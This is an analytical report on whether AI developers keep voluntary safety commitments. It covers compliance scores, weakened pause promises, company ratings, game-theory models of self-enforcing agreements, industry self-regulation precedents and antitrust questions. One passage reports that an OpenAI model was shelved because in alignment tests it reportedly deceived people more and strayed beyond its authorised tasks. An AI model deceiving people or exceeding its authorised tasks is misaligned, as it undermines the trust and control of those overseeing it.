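The King met AI leaders at Dumfries House in September 2026, and confidential talks followed, with the Ditchley Foundation as go-between. The foundation published the result on 4 December, the day the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace. In a speech there, he said the talks had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement".

The ten principles are broader than any of the earlier texts. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) includes among their themes AI that serves people and the environment, "prudence at the frontier", human accountability, opportunities in work and education, and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. LaCasse quotes a passage saying developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out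 principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that humans are to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions.

A company could accept all of these themes without changing anything. The foundation says that it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and that the principles should help people ask the right questions when AI raises new dilemmas. This is a reasonable use for a statement of values, but it makes a breach hard to identify. The September accord at least lets an outsider ask whether a company has an auditor, while a principle like "prudence" offers no similar test.

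It is unclear whether any company signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signatories. In its announcement, the foundation mentions only people who contributed to the principles, including participants from those companies and Amazon. George Osborne, who spoke for OpenAI, said that the company welcomed the principles, which is weaker than a promise to follow them. The foundation's wording is safer to rely on because the foundation ran the talks and had good reason to announce any signatures.

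LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles are binding. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) concludes that they are not, because they create no law and carry no penalties. Thesis9 thinks people could still cite them against the companies later. The nickname "Machina Carta", a pun on Magna Carta, came from newspaper front pages. Busby had also compared the Māori declaration to Magna Carta in 1835.

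### Who is missing

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part in all five arrangements. The absence of some large developers matters most in the September accord, which has the most concrete duties of the 2026 texts.

Only six people besides Trump signed the accord, although more than 30 sat at his table on 29 September and he said that a large group of leaders had signed. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk. The December lists have SpaceX in place of xAI, because xAI is now part of that company. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, were there but did not sign. Microsoft develops its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon both signed the 2023 and Seoul texts, so they have promised to test their models and publish safety frameworks, but they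 have not promised under the accord to hire an auditor.

Other companies have joined some of these commitments but not others. xAI did not sign the 2023 commitments but did sign at Seoul. Apple signed the 2023 commitments in their second year and is on none of the later lists. Nvidia joined the 2023 and Seoul commitments after they were first announced and was among the first signers of the accord, but it is not among the four companies reported to have joined the June review. The Ditchley Foundation names neither Meta nor xAI among the contributors to the Dumfries principles, although it also mentions "other major technology companies" without listing them.

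Of the five texts, only the Seoul commitments have Chinese signatories. Zhipu signed at the start, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Other leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, did not sign, but DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that agreed to separate safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024. Zuckerberg had the idea for the White House accord at a dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, but no Chinese developer signed it.

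## Whether AI developers have kept their promises

By the end of 2024, each of the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments could show that it had done something to meet them, but none could show that it had done everything it promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the promises with what the companies had published and gave them an average score of 53%. The score is based only on published evidence, so it doesn't measure the share of promises kept.

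### How the 2023 promises scored

The White House text sets no test for success, so the researchers turned 30 passages from its eight promises into yes-or-no questions, or indicators. Red-teaming, for example, has three indicators: whether the company's own staff attack its models, whether outsiders do, and whether the attacks cover all the dangers the text lists. A company scored a point if its own documents showed it had done what the passage described, and nothing if they did not or if the researchers found no relevant document. Press reports and leaks did not count.

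Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, giving 480 scores apiece. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises. "Protecting children", for instance, could mean stopping a model from producing abuse images or monitoring how young children use it.

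The researchers examined each company's flagship model as of 31 December 2024. For the eight companies that signed in September 2023, the White House had replaced the unclear phrase "current industry frontier" with a reference to the company's own best model.

OpenAI had the highest score, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%). It got every available point for red-teaming (3), sharing information (4), rewarding people who report flaws (2) and labelling AI-generated content (4). It also got two of three points for protecting model weights, five of seven for public reporting, three of four for research on social harms, and two of three for work on society's greatest challenges. The five points it missed included those for a programme to detect threats from insiders and a report on its model's limitations.

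Apple came last with four points, or 13.3%. It had joined a forum on AI safety, reported what its model could do, and done some work on safety research and privacy. But Apple signed the commitments only in July 2024, so it had about five months to produce evidence, while every other company had at least 15.

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
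| Publishing reports on new models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on social harms | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The overall average depends partly on how many indicators the researchers used for each promise. Public reporting has seven and rewards for reporting flaws have two, so public reporting counts for more than three times as much. If all eight promises counted equally, the average would fall from 53% to 49%.

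The score for labelling overstates how well the companies did. Half of them made no models that produce sound or images, and most of those companies got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other promise. Similarly, all 16 got a point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, under agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

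Every company reported its model's capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the listed dangers.

### The two figures for weight security

The study gives two averages for the promise to protect model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. Only the 17% figure matches the company scores it describes. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, scored 66.7%, or two points out of three. Amazon and Google scored one point each, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

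The higher figure comes from the study's tables, which give Palantir all three points and so raise the total to 11 out of 48. The text, however, lists Palantir among the eleven companies with zero and gives it an overall score three points lower. Perhaps the researchers corrected Palantir's score and forgot to update some of the figures. The error hardly affects the other results. Without those three points the overall average would be 52.7% instead of 53.3%.

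A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Describing security measures in detail can help an attacker, so a careful company may publish little. Some of the eleven also developed few models of their own and had less to protect. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that companies can disclose something about their security without revealing much that would help an attacker.

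### Who did better, and what the scores leave out

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September 2023. These two comparisons show nearly the same thing, because all six Forum members were among the first seven signers. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 36.7%, so signing early does not seem to have been enough for a high score.

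The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, since it publishes guidance on how to do so. Most members also earned a point directly for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. But the members include some of the largest technology companies, which have more staff to write reports and more reporters asking for them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

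The study's main weakness as a test of whether promises work is that it has no baseline. Some companies were already red-teaming their models and publishing reports before July 2023, and they earned the same points as a company that started because of its promise. The researchers recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they did and which of those things they would not have done without the commitment.

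The scores also measure disclosure rather than conduct. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in private and still score badly. A company's score could also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when other conduct undercut them. Meta, for example, got its point on child protection for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

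Companies are not reliable judges of their own compliance. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce claimed credit for rewarding people who find security flaws, but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 is much easier to check.

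By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The 12 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. xAI finished its framework late, with only a draft ready for the Paris summit and the completed document following in August.

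According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published no such policy: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counts eight signatories that failed to keep the promise, including all three Chinese ones.

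Unlike the White House scores, these dates provide a rough baseline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise cannot explain those. The other nine companies published theirs afterwards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of all the frameworks in 2025. That so many companies published around a deadline they had agreed to is probably the best evidence that a joint promise changed what AI developers did. The evidence is not conclusive, because the European Union was also drafting rules that would call for similar documents.

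The companies had also promised that each framework would include risk thresholds and a commitment to stop if the company could not stay below them. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On a strict reading, then, ten months after the deadline, six of the 20 signatories had frameworks that included everything promised.

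Even those frameworks left the companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

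Such low scores partly reflect the standard used, since nuclear power has had decades to work out its safety rules and AI developers have had a few years. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had already written down on each point. The companies could therefore have promised much more without devising new practices.

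### How companies rewrote their frameworks

The Seoul text lets companies revise their frameworks, and they may have good reasons to do so, such as finding that a test measures the wrong thing or that a new danger has appeared. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards.

Most revisions have weakened developers' existing promises. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares 12 pairs of earlier and later versions of developers' frameworks and finds 306 material changes, of which 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Moving a commitment is not the same as dropping it, but the share is still 75% when relocations are excluded. In nine of the 12 pairs, most of the changes weakened commitments. Developers repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds, which makes it harder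 for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed one.

The companies were also less open about changes that weakened their commitments. When they published accounts of their revisions, they left out 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened commitments. A reader who relied on these accounts would therefore get too favourable a picture.

The 75% figure excludes new commitments, and *Silent Revision* counts 173 of those. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all changes. Meta's 2026 revision alone added 57 commitments, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy added 26. So the frameworks have become longer and more detailed, while many of their older promises have become weaker. A count cannot show whether the additions or the weakenings matter more, because it gives a new promise to write a report the same weight as the loss of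 a promise to stop training a dangerous model.

Several companies have loosened exactly that promise, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which published its latest company ratings in July. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter controls on AI. It asked seven outside experts to review the evidence, and they described these changes:

- Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own if its safeguards fell short. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, replaced this with a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.
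- OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Its leaders can also overrule the internal group that advises on safety.
- Google DeepMind effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta also retreated from its pause commitments, although its newer framework describes the possible dangers in more detail.

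xAI's case is different, because its framework never committed it to much. The document sets out numerical thresholds that xAI "may utilize", in wording that METR quotes. The reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of a threshold to a decision about releasing the model, and no person or body with defined authority to make that decision. They called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

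Whether the other four companies have broken their promises depends on whether they are judged by their own frameworks or by their Seoul commitments. As far as anyone has shown, each has followed its own framework's rules for making changes. But their Seoul promise to stop when a model is too risky has no exception for what rivals do, and a framework that allows a company to go ahead because a competitor has done so is hard to reconcile with that promise. The companies could correctly reply that raising their own thresholds would have had the same effect without breaking any promise.

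No one has shown that any of these companies has trained or released a model that the older wording would have stopped. The change so far is in their promises, which are easier to document than a company's internal decisions.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all three made their support conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

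### The latest company ratings

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. A score of 4.3 corresponds to an A+. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) allows a comparison with the previous summer.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Signed at Seoul | Framework published by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
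| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | Yes | No |

Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework 16 months after the Seoul deadline. Signing is also a poor predictor of a company's score. Alibaba Cloud signed nothing at Seoul but scored higher than xAI and Mistral, which both signed.

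Six of the seven companies rated in both years improved their scores, even while the leading ones weakened their pause promises. Scores could rise because the index covers much more than promises, including how models perform on safety tests, how companies treat whistleblowers and whether they work for the military. Only one indicator deals specifically with the Seoul commitments. The institute has also added indicators since 2025, so small differences between the two years mean little.

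Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have strong concerns about advanced AI, so they were not a neutral sample of opinion. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. That may explain a low score for safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral never published the framework it had promised. *Silent Revision* compared texts and also found that companies have retreated, so the evidence for a retreat goes beyond the reviewers' opinions.

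The ratings also provide a baseline for judging the White House accord of September 2026, which promises outside auditors. In June, according to the Future of Life Institute, almost no company had an independent review of its safety evaluations. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic, the highest-rated company, had "no independent audit". Companies often paid the outsiders who tested their models, and OpenAI disclosed that some external testing ended only after its staff had been using the model widely for a while. If the six signatories hire independent auditors by 31 December, that will be new for most of them.

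### Releases and training that companies delayed

Companies have also held back models when no promise clearly required it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI dropped the release after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

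This was a real sacrifice for a company competing to sell the best model. The news came out the day before the White House accord, so the accord's controls cannot have been the cause. But it does not show that OpenAI would accept a long delay, and the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic went further that month. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic has also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

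Anthropic had weakened its written promise to pause nine months earlier, so its conduct in November 2026 showed more restraint than its policy would have led people to expect. One explanation is that the company wants to choose when to slow down. That freedom makes a pause easier to announce, but it gives competitors and the public no assurance that Anthropic will do the same next time.

Anthropic's six-week training delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated a median postponement of two to three days in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and its announcement does not stop anyone else from training. The estimate covers only timing, so the delay could still reduce the danger in other ways if Anthropic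 uses it to make its next model harder to steal or better behaved.

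## Why promises without an enforcer hold or fail

Anthropic made a sacrifice when it delayed training for six weeks, and no rival had to do the same. A joint promise is meant to get several companies to make such sacrifices together. Whether they will with nobody to force them depends mostly on what each could gain by breaking the promise and how soon the others would find out. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, is a way to work out when keeping a promise is in a company's interest.

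### When a shared statement is enough

Some promises need no enforcement because nobody gains by breaking them. Drivers on an island with no traffic rules could all keep left or all keep right. Once they announce that they will keep left, a driver who switches to the right only risks a crash. In a coordination problem like this, the announcement gives the drivers a focal point, an option each person picks because they expect everyone else to pick it.

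Guzman and Meyer, who study soft law (international agreements that are less than fully binding), write that a focal point is enough to produce compliance in such cases. But they rank this as the least significant of their four explanations for why states use soft law.

A company gains little by breaking a promise to use a common format for hidden labels on AI-generated images, because a label is more useful if other companies' software can read it. The chiefs probably also had little to gain by going back on their decision to keep de Thierry out, since a foreign king would have threatened all of them.

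### When each party gains by breaking the promise

Suppose two developers, A and B, each promise to test every new model for three months before releasing it. If both keep the promise, neither falls behind, but if only one does, the other takes its customers. The table gives A's payoff in each case, in made-up points.

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
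| A breaks it | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Any situation in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by breaking the promise whatever B does. If B keeps it, A gets 5 points (T) instead of 3 (R), and if B breaks it, A gets 1 (P) instead of 0 (S). B faces the same choice, so both break it and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it. Signing a declaration beforehand changes none of these numbers, so it should make no difference if the companies meet only once.

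Developers release new models repeatedly, however, so a company that breaks its promise now may face consequences later. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a company places on the next round, combining its patience with the chance that the next round will happen. If a company values next year's profit at 90% of this year's and sees an 80% chance that the arrangement will survive until then, its δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

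Suppose also that each company keeps the promise until the other breaks it, and then stops testing for good. A company that always keeps the promise gets

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A company that breaks it gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Keeping the promise pays at least as well when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), which rearranges to

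δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a company gains immediately by breaking the promise. The denominator is how far its payoff falls when the other company responds. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A company with a δ of 0.6 gets 7.5 points by keeping the promise and 6.5 by breaking it. With a δ of 0.4, it gets 5 points by keeping the promise and about 5.7 by breaking it.

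An agreement that meets this condition is self-enforcing, but the parties may still fail to keep it. If each expects the other to cheat, cheating is the best reply however patient they are. Above the threshold, the companies therefore face a coordination problem again, because mutual trust and mutual cheating are both stable. In this model, the main thing an unenforced public declaration can do is help them settle on trust.

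The punishment also has to be believable. When B stops testing to punish A, B's own payoff falls from 3 to 1, so B has a reason to forgive A and resume testing. If A expects forgiveness, the threat deters A much less. The chiefs at Waitangi had noticed a harsher version of this problem, since eleven of them could punish the twelfth only by going to war.

### Breaches that stay hidden

So far, B has seen A's breach by the end of the round. Suppose instead that B responds only after k rounds. A then collects T for k rounds before its payoff drops to P, and the same algebra gives

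δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With k = 1 this is the original condition. With k = 4, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, which is about 0.84.

| Rounds before the others respond (k) | Smallest δ at which the promise can hold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

The company with a δ of 0.72 would keep its promise if others discovered a breach within two rounds, but not if discovery took four. If nobody ever discovers a breach, no δ below 1 is high enough to make a company keep its promise.

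This is the best argument for the outside auditors that the September accord calls for. If a round is a three-month release cycle, a breach could stay hidden for about four rounds with yearly audits and about one round with quarterly audits. But an auditor who reports only to a company's own board does not shorten the delay for the other signatories, who never see the findings.

### A decisive lead, or a rival who never signed

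Some AI executives and forecasters think that one company could pull so far ahead that its rivals could never catch up. Suppose that breaking the promise gives a company a chance q of such a lead, after which it gets T in every later round whatever the others do. Its average payoff after a breach rises from P to qT + (1 − q)P, and the threshold becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/[(1 − q)(T − P)].

With the same payoffs as before, a 25% chance of a decisive lead raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67. A 50% chance raises it to 1, so even a very patient company would break the promise. Nobody knows the real value of q, the chance of a decisive lead, so companies act on what they believe it to be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. Faster progress makes it easier for a company to believe that the next model could settle the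 race.

A rival outside the agreement also raises the threshold. If the rival takes one point per round from each company that stops to test, and nothing from a company that races, R falls from 3 to 2 and the threshold rises to 0.75. If it takes two points, R equals P, and the signatories gain nothing by keeping their promise.

How much an outside rival matters depends on how long the signatories need to slow down. A Chinese competitor several months behind would gain little from a six-week delay but a great deal from a five-year one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as more hopeful about what the United States can do alone. Yet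 Amodei also argues against stopping altogether because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

### The chemical industry's test

In October 1989 the main trade association of American chemical companies launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and the government see as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

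Responsible Care's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify how far a company had to cut its pollution. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for poor performance.

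King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, had to report to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. Membership grew from 130 of these companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. To compare plants fairly, the researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

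Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and they did not improve faster after joining. In the simplest company-level comparison, members improved by 0.045 a year less than non-members (standard error 0.014), on a measure with a standard deviation of about 0.4. For total emissions, the yearly rate of improvement after 1990 also rose less among members (about 2 percentage points) than among non-members (about 11).

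The evidence that the programme made its members worse is weak. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, members' relative improvement no longer differed significantly from non-members'. More careful companies may also have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and the programme may have contributed by drawing attention to companies that had not joined. But the study found no sign that membership made a company clean up faster.

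The codes set no limit on pollution, so a company with high emissions had not clearly broken any promise. In terms of the model, k was large because nobody could say what counted as a breach. Secrecy alone does not explain this result, since the emissions were public. King and Lenox also describe membership as a possible "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike. A dirty company could then join for protection from criticism (adverse selection) and make less effort once inside (moral hazard).

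The industry later changed the programme. It replied to the study in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

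### Why nuclear operators did better

American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, judged it highly successful at reducing accident risk. King and Lenox compare it with Responsible Care and point out that INPO had fewer members and that government regulation limited competition among them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, also backed INPO. INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

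Each of these differences changes a term in the model. A power company with little competition could not take its neighbour's customers by spending less on safety, so T was lower. Inspections reduced k. The threat of a shutdown made P much worse. The companies also shared a reputation, since another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

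INPO is therefore an imperfect example of a promise without an enforcer, and a case study of one institution cannot separate its effect from the commission's. The case does suggest that an industry's own inspectors can be useful when someone else can act on what they find. AI developers are few, like nuclear operators, but they compete at least as hard as chemical companies.

### Experiments on promises

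In experiments, promises make a difference even between strangers who meet once, contrary to the model's prediction. In a study published in 2006, the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg had pairs of anonymous strangers play a game once. The first player could trust the second, who could then share the gains or keep the money. Sharing left the first player with nothing one time in six, so a first player who got nothing could not be sure the second had kept the money. Without any communication, 44% of the second players chose to share. When they could send a message first, 67% shared, and many used the message to promise that they would.

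Some people evidently dislike breaking their word even when nobody can catch them. Still, about a third of the second players who could send a message chose not to share.

Talking helps in longer games too, but it works better when combined with penalties. In 1992 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner reported experiments in which groups of eight drew on a shared resource that paid less when people overused it. In the version with the strongest temptation to overuse it, groups that could not talk achieved about a fifth of the best possible gain. One discussion raised this to a little over half, and repeated discussions raised it to nearly three-quarters. Groups that talked once and chose to let members fine each other reached about 90%, after subtracting the cost of the fines.

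Experiments also support the threshold for δ. The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette reported in 2011 that cooperation became rare in games below the threshold as players gained experience. Above it, some groups learned to cooperate and others did not, as one would expect if both trust and cheating are stable.

All three experiments used individuals playing for small sums. Executives may feel bound by a promise they made in person, but they answer to investors, and their successors may not feel bound by it. The results probably overstate how well a sense of honour can hold a company to its promises when billions of dollars are at stake.

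### Why parties choose texts that do not bind

Guzman finds it puzzling that states often make their own promises less credible by choosing soft law or leaving out monitoring. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, explains that informal agreements are quick to make and easy to change or abandon. They also avoid the political obstacles of ratification, and they don't visibly stake a country's reputation on keeping its word, as a treaty does. Such agreements can still deal with serious matters, and Lipson gives the example of the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

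Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, extend the argument to companies and activists. They define hard law as precise, legally binding obligations that a third party has authority to interpret or apply. An agreement is softer when any of these features is weaker, and they stress that parties often prefer softer agreements. The September accord is weak on legal obligation and third-party authority, but its December deadlines made it more precise. Responsible Care was weak on all three.

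Penalties also do harm. Under Guzman and Meyer's loss avoidance theory, harder law brings heavier sanctions, which deter more violations. But sanctions between states usually do the parties more harm than good overall. If some violations will happen anyway, the parties may prefer a weaker text to a strong one that makes every breach more damaging to them all. The northern chiefs similarly had reason not to punish Waikato, because doing so would probably have started a general war.

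AI pledges only partly fit Lipson's account. Companies can make and change them quickly, but the pledges are highly public. Executives signed the latest one at the White House in front of the press. That publicity lowers the temptation to break them. In the worked example, if a company that breaks its pledge loses one point in that round because customers or staff leave, T falls from 5 to 4 and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.33. This works only if the public hears about the breach.

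### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. A deal to improve AI models more slowly could be such an agreement. When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, he wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered that companies did not need to wait for an exemption. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports both remarks. It also reports that four paying subscribers sued the companies on 18 September, claiming that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable.

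According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on executives' public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. It contains no leaked documents and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. A court may decide that replies to an essay do not amount to an agreement. Still, the case shows that the clarity and publicity a joint promise needs to serve as a focal point also make it more useful as evidence against the companies.

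Most lawyers who have commented think AI developers have room to cooperate without a special antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) gathered the views of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance, such as Justice Department letters responding to a specific plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing a Supreme Court case about professional engineers, doubted that the law lets officials weigh safety against lost competition. The Chamber is a business lobby, so its experts may not be representative. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks existing legal routes leave developers more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

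The companies have nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration suspects them of trying to keep out competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Uncertainty can deter companies even from lawful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argued that developers were avoiding serious engagement with each other because they feared legal, financial and reputational harm. By September 2026 that fear had weakened, at least at OpenAI, whose policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

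As King and Lenox note, competition law also often restricts the penalties an industry can impose on members who break a collective agreement. This partly explains why the chemical association had so little control. If AI developers cannot safely fine or boycott a company that cheats, their main remaining punishment is to stop keeping the promise themselves. If the promise concerns safety, much of the resulting harm would fall on the public.

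### Which AI promises should hold

The table applies the model to promises that AI developers have made. Its entries are judgements, since nobody has measured the payoffs.

| Promise | Gain from breaking it | When others would notice | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated images in a common format | Little or none | Soon | Most companies keep it |
| Publish a policy or hire an auditor by a set date | Small | Soon after the deadline | Most keep it, though the content may be thin |
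| Protect model weights | Small, because theft also hurts the company | Perhaps only after a theft | Companies protect them as far as it suits their own interests |
| Test thoroughly and give priority to research on social harms | Moderate | Late or never | Effort declines when money or time is short |
| Stop developing a dangerous model while rivals continue | Large | Soon for a release, late for training | Companies accept short delays but not long ones |

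The record since 2023 mostly fits the model. Labelling scored highest of the eight White House promises, and most of the companies that signed at Seoul published a safety framework. This is weak confirmation, because the results were known before anyone compared them with the model. The model also does not explain why eight of the Seoul signatories failed to produce a full framework when doing so took so little effort. Perhaps they expected no one to punish them, or cared less about their reputation for safety. King and Lenox found that better-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, which suggests that reputation matters more to companies the public recognises.

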